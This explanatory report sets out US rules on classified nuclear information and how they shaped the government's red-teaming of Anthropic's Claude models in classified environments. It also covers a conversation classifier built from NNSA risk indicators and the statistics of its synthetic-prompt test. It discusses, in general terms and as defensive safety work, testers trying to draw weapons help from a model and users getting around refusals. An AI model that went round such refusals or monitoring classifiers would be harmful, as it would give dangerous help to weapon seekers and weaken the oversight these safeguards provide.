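# Security clearances and classified information between AI companies and nuclear weapons laboratories

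## Who may see nuclear weapons information, and under what rules

In the United States, secret information about nuclear weapons is subject to its own legal rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this information, and the Department of Energy controls it. People may read it only if the government has investigated them and their work requires it. These rules affect companies that build large AI models because the companies want to stop their models from helping anyone make a nuclear weapon, and the government holds much of the knowledge needed to judge that danger. Government specialists have tested Anthropic's model, Claude, in a classified facility. OpenAI, a competitor, has used staff with security clearances in its work with Los Alamos, one of the laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons.

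Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a new model about nuclear weapons and gets a page of confident explanation. The engineer, who trained in computer science, cannot tell whether the page is right, half right or nonsense, and so cannot tell whether releasing the model would be dangerous. A weapons physicist could probably tell after one reading, but is not allowed to say. Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access to secret nuclear information "must not confirm or expand upon" the technical accuracy of such information in the open literature. The reasoning is that a comment can do more damage than the publication did, because readers then know which page to trust. A denial is hardly safer, because readers can use enough denials to narrow down what is true.

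Most U.S. nuclear weapons physicists work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the nuclear weapons program, or for its three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia, whose main site is also in New Mexico, engineers most of the rest of the weapon. Private contractors operate all three for the government, so a laboratory physicist is usually a contractor's employee. The rules therefore already allow people outside the civil service to handle weapons secrets, and an AI company's engineer goes through much the same procedure.

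### Restricted Data

These secrets are legally classed as Restricted Data. Part 1045 defines Restricted Data as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to generate energy, except data that the Department of Energy has declassified or formally removed from the category. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the notice that introduced the present Part 1045, traces the department's government-wide authority over Restricted Data to the Act. Other agencies therefore cannot relax the rules to make an AI test easier.

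Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, describe ordinary classified information, or "national security information", as "born in the open" because it stays open until an official acts to make it secret. Restricted Data, by contrast, is "born secret". It counts as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, perhaps even if the producer is a private company or its model.

The department's procedure is less absolute than the doctrine sounds. The department presumes that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the director of its Office of Classification rules on it. The director weighs, among other things, whether the information would help another country or a terrorist group develop a weapon, whether publication would benefit public discussion, and whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would discredit the classification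 system. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

Part 1045 also sets starting presumptions about what is secret. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, as are the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material. Basic physics and chemistry, generic weapons effects and general descriptions of production processes are presumed open. A single subject can therefore include both open general descriptions and secret working details. This makes testing an AI model awkward, because a model trained on public text will have lawfully learned much of the open material, and the tester wants to know whether its knowledge goes beyond that.

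Restricted Data also lasts. An ordinary classified document can carry a date on which its secrecy ends. No such date ever applies to Restricted Data, which stays secret until an authorized official acts. Nor does a leak release it, under the text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data* in force in August 2026, although a sufficiently credible disclosure will lead the department to consider declassification. (A neighboring category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of weapons, and the Departments of Energy and Defense control it jointly.)

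The regulations that carry out the Act are less permanent than the secrecy it imposes. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published on 29 May, would have attached expiry dates to many of the department's rules, with Part 1045 expiring after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The department withdrew the measure after adverse comments on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal was still pending at that point. If Part 1045 ever lapsed in this way, the Act would still keep the information secret, but there would no longer be a published procedure for deciding what is secret or for releasing any of it.

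### Level and category

A classified nuclear document carries two labels, a level and a category, which outsiders often confuse. The classification level shows how much harm disclosure would do. Top Secret means "exceptionally grave damage", Secret means "serious damage", and Confidential, in the case of Restricted Data, means "undue risk to the common defense and security". The category shows which body of law makes the document secret, and therefore whose rules apply. A document marked Secret/Restricted Data would do serious damage if disclosed and falls under the Atomic Energy Act.

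The pairing determines who may read the information. The Department of Energy grants two clearances, Q and L, and holders of either may read only what they need for their work. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations (Part 117), defines what each clearance covers as follows.

| Document | L clearance | Q clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Restricted Data | yes | yes |
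| Secret Restricted Data | no | yes |
| Top Secret Restricted Data | no | yes |
| Secret national security information | yes | yes |
| Top Secret national security information | no | yes |

An L holder may thus read a Secret diplomatic cable but not a Secret weapon drawing, though both carry the same level.

### What one employee needs

Suppose an engineer at an AI company needs to read a document marked Secret/Restricted Data, which contains a laboratory's assessment of the answers given by the company's model. 32 CFR Part 117 governs contractors that handle classified information. *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016), or 10 CFR Part 710, governs the Department of Energy's own decisions about individuals.

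The company must request the clearance on the engineer's behalf, after establishing that access is essential to work under a classified contract. It must limit requests to the minimum number of people and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". An AI company therefore cannot have its safety team cleared in advance in case a nuclear question comes up. The engineer must also provide original or certified proof of US citizenship. In rare cases, a non-citizen with urgently needed skills can receive limited access to some Secret or Confidential information, but never to Restricted Data.

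The engineer then submits fingerprints and the Questionnaire for National Security Positions (SF 86). The company's security officer may check that the form is complete but may not share its contents within the company. Investigators then check automated records and, if the case requires it, conduct interviews. An L clearance requires a Tier 3 investigation, and a Q clearance requires the more demanding Tier 5. Because the document is Secret/Restricted Data, this engineer needs a Q clearance.

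The department's decision is "a comprehensive, common-sense judgment" under government-wide guidelines, and officials resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The applicant must give them "full, frank, and truthful answers", and refusing to cooperate can end the process. If the investigation finds nothing derogatory, officials must decide in the applicant's favor. Otherwise, they consider how serious and recent the conduct was, why it happened, and whether it leaves the person open to pressure. If talking to the applicant does not resolve the doubt, the applicant can receive a letter of reasons, as detailed as security permits, and then has 20 days to request a hearing before an administrative judge.

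The department can re-examine a clearance holder's background at any time. Once a local security director recommends suspending a clearance, the responsible manager has two working days to act. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), the notice that introduced Part 117, also requires cleared contractor staff to report activities such as foreign travel and foreign contacts.

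An engineer who already holds a clearance from Pentagon work can skip much of this process, because agencies accept each other's investigations when the scope is sufficient. But the agency that controls Restricted Data still decides separately whether to grant access to it, and a temporary Secret clearance does not count towards that access.

Even a Q clearance only makes the engineer eligible for access. Before seeing any classified information, the engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness and takes training in how to recognize Restricted Data and who must review it. Then someone who holds the document has to decide that the engineer needs it for the work, a requirement called need to know. For example, a Q holder who works on warhead maintenance isn't entitled to read an AI test report, and permission to read that report doesn't cover the design data behind it.

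The document must be read in a controlled area and, outside working hours, kept in an approved container or vault or in a specially protected area. Weapons laboratories have such places, but an AI company would need approval for its own. Any computer that processes the document must be authorized for both the document's classification level and its category. NNSA (2026) announced on 30 June that a cloud environment it had set up with Amazon Web Services to connect its laboratories, plants and sites was the first to receive enterprise authorization for Secret/Restricted Data. Printouts and files from a classified system must also go to a reviewer, unless they are properly marked working papers or have already been reviewed as a final product.

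### What the company needs

The engineer's employer needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified work. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the conditions. A company can have this clearance without approval to store classified material on its premises.

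A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and can do so only when the company needs to see classified information to bid for or carry out a contract or agreement. An AI company that is worried about its model must therefore still find an agency that wants the work done. The company must be organized under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful dealing. The senior official with ultimate authority over the facility, the security officer, and the official in charge of guarding against insider threats all need personal clearances. The government may require clearances for other key managers or let the company formally exclude them from classified material.

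A narrower version is available for a single, closely defined contract if the sponsoring office shows a compelling need and formally accepts the risk. In principle, it seems to suit one round of model tests, though it still requires a sponsor and the same basic conditions.

The foreign-ownership review treats a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence when a foreign interest could direct its management in a way that might expose classified information or disrupt a classified contract, even if that power has never been used. The foreign interest may be a government, a firm or a person who is not an American national. Besides shares, the review considers loans, contracts, foreign income and the right to choose directors.

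A new applicant that fails this test stays ineligible until it adopts measures that satisfy the government. These measures are stricter when the foreign shareholder has more influence. If the shareholder has no right to a board seat, a resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. If it has a seat but not control, the company may need a security control agreement, under which at least one cleared American citizen sits on the board as an outside director. If a foreign owner has effective control, the company needs a stricter arrangement, such as a special security agreement.

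At that last stage Restricted Data raises the bar. It belongs to what Part 117 calls "proscribed information", and under a special security agreement the government must normally find that the company's access is consistent with the national interest. The Department of Energy has to concur. The Information Security Oversight Office, a federal office that oversees the handling of classified information, has explained that a company may start on some other proscribed material as soon as the finding is favorable, but for Restricted Data must wait for the concurrence. (Congress has lifted the national-interest requirement for certain companies with Australian, British or Canadian parents.)

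An AI company's employee could perhaps avoid these requirements, because Part 117 lets agencies grant access directly to individuals they designate, and Part 710 extends to consultants and anyone else the Secretary of Energy names. An engineer might then read the document as an adviser to the government, while the employer stays uncleared and learns nothing from it. Permits for access to Restricted Data also exist, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Categories of available information* (1976) excludes Top Secret material and anything on the design, manufacture or use of weapons, so the permits do not help a company check whether its model has described a weapon correctly.

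### How a classified finding becomes releasable

Instead of clearing the reader, the government can rewrite a finding so that people without clearances may receive it. Such a finding is called releasable, but it need not be public. Controlled unclassified information falls between classified and public. It is information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and for which a law or government-wide policy requires or permits controls on storage and sharing. An approved recipient at an AI company can read it without a clearance but may not post it online. The label does not cover what a company produces for itself and keeps in its own systems, such as a test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge that the company writes and runs without government material.

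A laboratory tester who questions a model and writes up the results must mark the draft as a working paper and protect it at the highest classification level and category it might contain until a derivative classifier reviews it. A derivative classifier is a person trained to apply existing classification decisions within a field of expertise. This reviewer compares the draft with classification guides, which list in detail what is secret and at what level. Even unclassified guides go only to people who need them.

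If no guide covers the point, which seems quite likely with something as new as an AI test, the question goes to the director of the Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance applies. If it does not, the director has 90 days from receipt of the question to report a new decision. In the meantime, the draft counts as at least Secret.

Under Part 1045, two unclassified facts can become classified when a writer combines them in a particular way, and a large collection of unclassified items can become classified because of its selection, arrangement or completeness. Both provisions matter for model testing. All hundred of the tester's questions might come from an open textbook, yet the full set, with the model's correct answers marked as correct, could show readers which public statements to believe.

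If the draft contains Restricted Data, the tester can move the classified parts into a classified addendum and leave a body that others may read. Part 1045 favors this when it is important to release as much as possible to the public. If the document is not for public release, a derivative classifier can instead remove the classified portions, but only if the classifier's own agency wrote the document, its paragraphs are individually marked, and an authorized person checks what is left. Paragraph markings are optional for Restricted Data, and a document classified as a compilation never carries them, so this shorter method may be unavailable for the kind of document a large test produces.

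The rule is stricter for public release. The draft goes to the Department of Energy, and only authorized officials may identify and remove the Restricted Data. An AI company that wants to quote a laboratory's result in a published safety report depends on that review.

The company is likely to receive only general findings. A statement that the model gave no meaningful help might be released, but a statement that the model got its third step right almost certainly would not, because it would confirm a technical detail. The company may learn that it has a problem, and perhaps in which broad area, but not what the problem is, which limits how precisely it can target a fix.

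### What cleared staff may not do

An engineer who has read a classified document may share its contents with colleagues at the company only if each has the right clearance and a need to know. This applies regardless of seniority, so a chief executive who holds a Q clearance but doesn't need the details has no right to them. Sharing with foreign colleagues is even more restricted, because the United States shares Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation.

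The engineer also may not grade the model's answers for colleagues, because marking a secret detail as correct discloses it, wherever it first appeared. The no-comment rule refers to "the open literature", which may not include a chatbot's reply in a private test, but that wording gives the engineer little protection.

Anyone with access to Restricted Data who writes something that might contain it must submit the text for review, even if the material came from public sources. At an AI company, this rule could cover even simple documents, such as a list of blocked terms, a set of test questions, or examples for training a filter. An uncleared colleague could draft the same list from a library book without having to submit it. The review requirement therefore delays the cleared engineer, who is the person best informed to build the safeguard.

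People who violate these rules can lose their jobs, and some violations are crimes. As Zhang and Henderson summarize the Act, someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe the data will be used to do so, faces fines and imprisonment, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

Part 1045 encourages cleared staff to challenge a classification they think is improper and protects them from retaliation for doing so. The agency must give a first response within 60 days, and after 180 days without an answer the challenger can appeal to the director of the Office of Classification. Staff can also submit written proposals, through secure channels, to declassify Restricted Data.

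## The government's tests of Claude in a Top Secret cloud

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it give harmful help. The specialists wanted to know whether someone could use Claude to develop a nuclear weapon, and they worked in a computing environment meant for Top Secret information. Anthropic made the work public in November 2024 through Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a Top Secret environment.

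By then NNSA was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out in June, under a pilot program that ran through February 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude models "in a secure environment" for a year before the two sides began building safeguards together, and that the evaluations were still going on. Anthropic didn't name the later models. It said there that the partnership began in April 2024, but its system cards (the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and safety tests) give February of that year. Perhaps the two sides signed an agreement in February and started testing in April.

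Claude 3 Sonnet was already on the market when the tests began, so it did not have to pass them before release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been available for about five months when Axios reported on its testing. The results could still improve safeguards on a model in use or influence decisions about the next one.

The project may have had a second purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in Top Secret environments, which sounds more like preparing the model for government work than checking what it might tell the public. The two aims are compatible, but a model could meet only one of them. A weapons laboratory might want Claude to discuss nuclear weapons competently with cleared staff, but that ability would be dangerous in the public version.

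### Why the model went to the testers

NNSA could in theory have given Anthropic a set of secret questions and a marking scheme. Anthropic would have needed a facility clearance, a government sponsor, approved computers and staff with Q clearances. The few people who read the questions could not have discussed them with most of their colleagues, and NNSA would have had no way to take the secrets back.

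Using the public version of Claude would have sent the testers' questions to the computers that serve Anthropic's ordinary customers, which are not approved for classified material. A question containing Restricted Data would itself have been a disclosure. Even if every question were unclassified, a long series of them might be classified as a whole, because it would show what weapons specialists think is worth asking.

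Moving the model avoids both problems. A trained model consists of large files of numbers and the software that runs them, and a copy can run on any suitable computers without a connection to the company that made it. Amazon Web Services already ran a separate cloud for the government's Top Secret work, and Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon to prepare Claude for government use, according to Axios. A week before the nuclear tests became public, Anthropic had also announced a partnership with Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir to offer Claude to American intelligence agencies, so it had a commercial reason to get its models running on classified systems, apart from NNSA's needs.

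Neither side has described the procedure in detail, but the classification rules suggest its outline. Anthropic supplies a copy of the model, and NNSA staff question it inside the closed environment. Specialists with the right clearances judge the answers, which stay in that environment. A reviewer then decides which conclusions can be shared with people without clearances, and Anthropic receives only those.

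Anthropic almost certainly doesn't see most of the test questions or Claude's answers. No public document says this outright, but it follows from the company's statement that NNSA shares only general results. In at least one exception, NNSA later gave Anthropic some example prompts for its work on a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. NNSA doesn't get the conversations of Claude's users, which Anthropic said it had to protect, so the testers must guess how someone trying to make a weapon might approach the model.

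The separation also makes the tests harder to do well. A model's first answer is often a poor guide to what it can do, and getting it to show its full ability takes skills that Anthropic's engineers have and weapons physicists may lack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how the company draws out the model's abilities in its own tests, most of which concern biology. Engineers study the model's failures, rewrite the prompts, and give it search and research tools. Where refusals would interfere, they use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training and safeguards that make the public model decline harmful requests.

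Anthropic and NNSA have not said whether the nuclear testers had any of this. The version of Claude they tested matters most. If its safeguards were on, a reassuring result might mean only that the model had refused to answer, and a user who got around the refusals would find it more knowledgeable than the testers had. Testing a helpful-only version would better measure what Claude knows, but would overstate what an ordinary user can get from it. Tools also matter, since a Top Secret cloud has no connection to the public internet and a copy of Claude running there cannot search the web unless someone builds a substitute. If a prompt fails for a trivial reason, an engineer without a clearance can't look at it and suggest a better one.

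### Which secrets the tests could use

Testing Claude in a Top Secret cloud did not necessarily allow the testers to show it every kind of nuclear secret. Approval for a classification level does not cover every category of information, so a system approved for Top Secret intelligence reports is not automatically approved for a weapon drawing marked Secret/Restricted Data.

NNSA's Secret/Restricted Data cloud of June 2026 is relevant to the earlier tests because it was "the first cloud environment to receive enterprise authorization" for such data. Designers at the laboratories and staff at the production plants can use it to share engineering tools, run simulations and analyze data. It will also host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program begun by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The cloud's announcement does not mention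 Anthropic, Claude or the testing of AI models for dangerous knowledge.

If no cloud had this authorization before June 2026, the people who tested Claude in 2024 and 2025 may have been unable to put Restricted Data into their prompts. This inference could be wrong. The word "enterprise" suggests an authorization covering NNSA's sites as a whole, so a single laboratory or project could have had a narrower one earlier. NNSA could also have run some tests on its own classified computers instead of in a cloud.

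The testers may not have needed to put Restricted Data in their prompts. Someone trying to build a first weapon has no access to American secrets, so a realistic test would use questions an outsider would ask. A specialist would use secret knowledge to recognize which parts of an answer are right, and could do so mentally or on a different computer with the proper authorization.

Claude's answers are more of a problem. If the born-secret doctrine extends to a model's output, an accurate enough answer could put Restricted Data on a system not authorized to hold it. NNSA must have expected this, because the test was meant to find such answers. That seems a fairly good reason to think that the testing environment had some narrower authorization, or that NNSA had a procedure for quickly moving such answers to an authorized system.

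Restricted Data in the prompt would matter for one kind of test, in which the tester imitates a state program seeking help. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic distinguishes between helping people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, and helping "moderately-resourced state programs". A state program may already hold secret results, and might ask a model to interpret them or find a mistake in them. To imitate that, a tester would have to give the model similar material. The 2026 cloud could make such tests easier, although its authorization covers Secret/Restricted Data and NNSA mentioned no Top Secret equivalent.

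### What Anthropic received and what it published

Anthropic described the feedback in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The company runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relies on the partnership with NNSA. It does not publish the results, but they inform "the co-development of targeted safety measures". NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic because the details are sensitive.

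The card gives no examples of the high-level metrics or the guidance. A metric could be an overall score, a comparison with an earlier model, or a rating such as low or moderate risk. Guidance could be a warning that one broad subject needs more care. Anthropic receives only releasable findings.

Anthropic needed these findings to choose safeguards for its models. Under the policy in force at the time, that choice depended on whether it judged that a new model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the Claude Opus 4.5 card, one team at the company writes a report on the model's capabilities, another criticizes it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide. The card has about twelve pages on biological tests, with scores and, for most tests, a threshold, but one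 paragraph on nuclear and radiological risks. Only people in this process who held clearances and had a need to know, if there were any, could check NNSA's reasoning as they could check the biologists'.

Anthropic also does not state in the paragraph that NNSA tested Claude Opus 4.5. It writes that the partnership exists "to evaluate our AI models", which may well include Opus 4.5, but the same words appeared in successive cards and would also be true if NNSA had tested only some of the models.

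The wording hardly changed for nine months. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 removed a repeated word, and the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 changed only the punctuation of "U.S." Anthropic then rewrote the policy on which this part of the cards was based. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February. Its weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. The closest it comes to nuclear weapons is a threshold for AI that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The policy lists "weapons development" as one example of a sensitive field there, but Anthropic says its evaluations for this threshold will focus on AI research for now.

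Anthropic's next card, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, was published in April and followed the new policy. It has a chapter on "CB evaluations" instead of the "CBRN evaluations" in earlier cards, and its table of contents lists no nuclear section. But in a short passage on external testing, Anthropic wrote that it had given the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", to evaluate risks that included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It did not name the organizations. NNSA is an obvious candidate for the nuclear part, but another agency or another country's government could have done that testing.

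By July, even that statement was missing from the passage on external testing. In the corresponding lines of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic thanks outside testers and refers readers to later sections for what each one did. The table of contents again has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks. The summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 that Anthropic (2026) published in the autumn discuss chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear weapons. Summaries omit many things, so this is only weak evidence about what testing took place.

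*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that Anthropic gave no reason for dropping nuclear risks from the policy. It suggests that the company may have come to think these risks are unlikely to result in catastrophic harm. This is plausible, since a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which advice cannot supply. NNSA's tests might also have supported this conclusion, although outsiders cannot tell. The federal ban on Anthropic came three days after the policy took effect, so it cannot explain the change, though it may have affected the tests.

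Anthropic's public accounts of the work do not include the number of questions, their subjects, the scores, or the standard for a worrying result. The company has not disclosed whether any version of Claude failed, or whether a nuclear finding ever delayed or changed a release. In November 2024 it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. Nine months later it announced that it would share its approach to the conversation classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing that approach could help another company build a filter but would not reveal what NNSA had found.

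### How much a score reveals

An invented example shows why NNSA might prefer to send Anthropic a high-level metric. Suppose the testers have 200 secret questions and mark each of the model's answers right or wrong. They could send the company just the total or the mark for every question.

Information theorists measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The total can take 201 values, from 0 to 200, so it carries at most log₂(201) bits, or about 7.7. In practice it carries less, because some totals are much more likely than others. If the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each question right, most totals fall fairly close to 100 and the total carries about 4.9 bits, while the full list of marks carries 200 bits.

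As one intermediate option, the testers could divide the questions into ten subjects of 20 each and report ten subtotals. Each subtotal has 21 possible values, so it carries at most about 4.4 bits.

| What the company receives | Most information it can carry | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Decide whether to act |
| One total out of 200 | 7.7 bits | Compare one model with another |
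| Ten subject subtotals | 43.9 bits | Choose which subjects to work on |
| A mark for every question | 200 bits | Correct particular answers, if it also has the questions |

The last two rows depend on what comes with the numbers. Anthropic would learn very little about what to repair from a string of 200 marks without questions or subject names. With the questions attached, the marks show which topics the testers consider important, and a mark of "right" beside an answer confirms that answer. The number of bits doesn't measure harm, because a single mark that confirmed a critical detail could do more damage than every total NNSA ever sent.

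Repeated total scores can also reveal what is on the test. If Anthropic trained a new version of the model to refuse everything on one subject, changed nothing else, and saw the total fall from 150 to 138, it would know that 12 of the model's right answers were on that subject. By repeating this with other subjects, it could work out roughly what the secret test covers. At 7.7 bits each, 27 totals could in principle carry as much information as the full set of marks. NNSA could guard against this by limiting the number of retests, changing the questions or rounding the scores. Rounding to the nearest 20 would leave 11 possible results, or about 3.5 bits per total, but it would also hide most small improvements from the company.

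The total's main weakness is that it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Suppose that 150 of the questions are textbook physics and 50 concern steps that would hold up a weapon maker. A model that answers all the textbook questions and none of the others scores 150, and so does a model that answers 100 of the textbook questions and all 50 of the critical ones. If NNSA counted only the critical questions, the total would be a better measure of danger, but it still wouldn't show Anthropic which answers to prevent.

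A company that knows only that its model's score is too high has to use broad remedies. It can make the model refuse most nuclear questions, which would frustrate engineering students, reactor operators and people who work in nuclear medicine. It can also remove nuclear material from the training data, which would make the model less useful to the same people, and send it back for another test. A narrower fix requires knowing which questions matter, and that is the information NNSA has most reason to withhold.

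The "guidance" that accompanies the metrics can ease this problem, because a specialist who has read the answers can choose what is most worth passing on. A sentence naming a broad area of concern may be more useful to the company than a precise score, and may still be fit to release. In 2025 NNSA went further and gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators in a form that staff without clearances could use. These indicators are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation concerns weapons development.

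## The list of warning signs that Anthropic was allowed to see

NNSA designed the risk indicators to separate conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the indicators to build a conversation classifier, which was already running on a share of Claude's traffic when the company announced the program in August 2025.

Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the list or disclosed its length. It is probably controlled unclassified information, and almost certainly not classified. Anthropic wrote only that NNSA had developed it "at a classification level such that it could be shared with our team", which could also describe a Secret list shared with a few cleared employees. But software built from a Secret list would probably have been classified too, and could not have run on the ordinary computers that serve Claude's customers.

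A risk indicator can name a subject to watch for without giving the facts about it. Export controls already work in a similar way. Governments publish lists of equipment that companies may not export without a license because it has nuclear uses, and a customs officer can stop a shipment without knowing how the part would fit into a weapons program. A list of risk indicators still reveals which subjects worry the specialists, which is presumably why it has not become public.

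### What a builder needs

A conversation classifier scores how worrying a conversation looks and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic compares this to a spam filter. A crude version could search for words such as "plutonium", but it would also flag historians, reactor engineers and people discussing a film about Los Alamos. A better classifier requires a description of the threat (who might misuse the model, and what help would matter to them), a list of topics, labelled examples, and someone competent to review the mistakes, and Anthropic got some of each.

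| What the builder needs | What Anthropic had | What it probably lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Threat description | High-level guidance from the red-teaming | The testers' questions, Claude's answers and most of the reasons for concern |
| Topic list | NNSA's risk indicators | Any indicator too sensitive to release |
| Labeled examples | Some prompts from NNSA and hundreds of its own | Questions that contain Restricted Data |
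| Error review | NNSA's check of results on invented prompts | NNSA's opinion of real conversations |

The reasons missing from the list may matter most. A topic might be listed because hardly anyone outside a weapons program asks about it, in which case a single question is evidence about the person asking, even if Claude answers badly. Or it might be listed because a correct answer would save a weapon maker a year of work. A student's innocent question can then be as risky as a spy's, and the monitoring program should examine Claude's reply. An engineer who has the topic without the reason can't tell which case to build for.

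Anthropic also tried to hire people who could supply some of this knowledge. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, with a salary of $315,000 to $340,000, was for a nuclear specialist who would build, among other things, conversation classifiers that distinguish civilian nuclear programs from weapons development. It listed familiarity with NNSA's programs and the ability to work with classified information as desirable but not essential, and mentioned the challenge of "working with highly classified nuclear data". So Anthropic may have expected at least one of its builders to handle material that the rest of the team could not see. That person would understand the indicators better, but the review requirement would slow them down.

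### Invented prompts and two kinds of secrecy

The builders then had to check that the program worked. They could not run the obvious test of having weapons specialists read a few hundred real chats and pick out any that worried them, because NNSA could not read users' chats and Anthropic did not have access to NNSA's secrets.

They used synthetic prompts, written for the test, instead of real conversations. NNSA gave Anthropic some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, each with an expected label of harmful or benign. Anthropic ran these through the conversation classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, they used more than 300 prompts in total, and a company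 spokesperson cited privacy as the reason for not using real conversations.

This arrangement suits the classification rules fairly well. Anthropic's uncleared engineers could write the prompts without government review. NNSA had to comment on them, but labeling a question "harmful" confirms much less than marking an answer "right", because it shows only that the subject is sensitive. NNSA revealed very little when it agreed with the label Anthropic expected, and more when it disagreed, both to Anthropic and to anyone who might steal the file.

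Synthetic prompts are only as varied as the people or programs that write them. Someone writing a harmful prompt will tend to make it recognizably harmful, but a real weapon maker would have reason to split the request into smaller questions, spread them over several days, and use the vocabulary of a reactor course. NNSA's judgment would be most useful on ambiguous conversations like these, which it could not see. Anthropic could partly get around this by writing synthetic copies of ambiguous real conversations, with the user's details changed, and sending them to NNSA. It has not disclosed whether it does.

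### What the August 2025 test measured

Anthropic reported that the conversation classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, and that 96.2% of all its labels were correct. The classifier missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts. Axios at first mistook these for harmless conversations that had been wrongly flagged, but later corrected its story.

Anthropic did not publish how many of the prompts were harmful, but its percentages determine the share. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. The share of wrong labels overall (3.8%) must therefore equal the share of harmful prompts missed (5.2%) multiplied by the harmful share of the whole set, *h*:

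0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were harmful. If all of the "more than 300" prompts counted toward the score, the smallest set that matches the published percentages has about 230 harmful prompts, 12 of which were missed, and 80 to 90 benign ones.

The overall accuracy of 96.2% means little outside that mixture. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

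The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence that the program's false-alarm rate is low. If the program wrongly flags a fraction *f* of benign prompts, the chance that it makes no mistake on 80 of them is (1 − *f*)⁸⁰. A program with a 1% false-alarm rate would therefore get a clean result about 45% of the time. The chance drops to 5% at a rate of about 3.7%, so by the usual statistical convention the test rules out only rates above that. To rule out rates above 0.01%, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. The company wrote that the result suggested the program would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to support that claim.

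The detection rate has better statistical support. Its range is roughly 91% to 97%, based on 230 harmful prompts. But Anthropic refined the program between rounds and has not disclosed whether the final score came from prompts it had also used for refinement. Axios wrote that the company used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the program. If these were the same prompts, the score is probably too high.

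### From 300 prompts to a million conversations

False alarms matter because almost nobody who uses Claude is trying to build a nuclear weapon. If, for illustration, one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones. At a detection rate of 94.8%, the conversation classifier would flag about 95 of them. The number of false alarms would depend on how often it wrongly flagged the other 999,900.

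| False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | about 37,000 | 0.26% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At 3.7%, fewer than three flags in a thousand are real. A reviewer spending five minutes on each flag would need about 3,100 hours, compared with 16 hours at 0.01%. All four rates are consistent with the test results.

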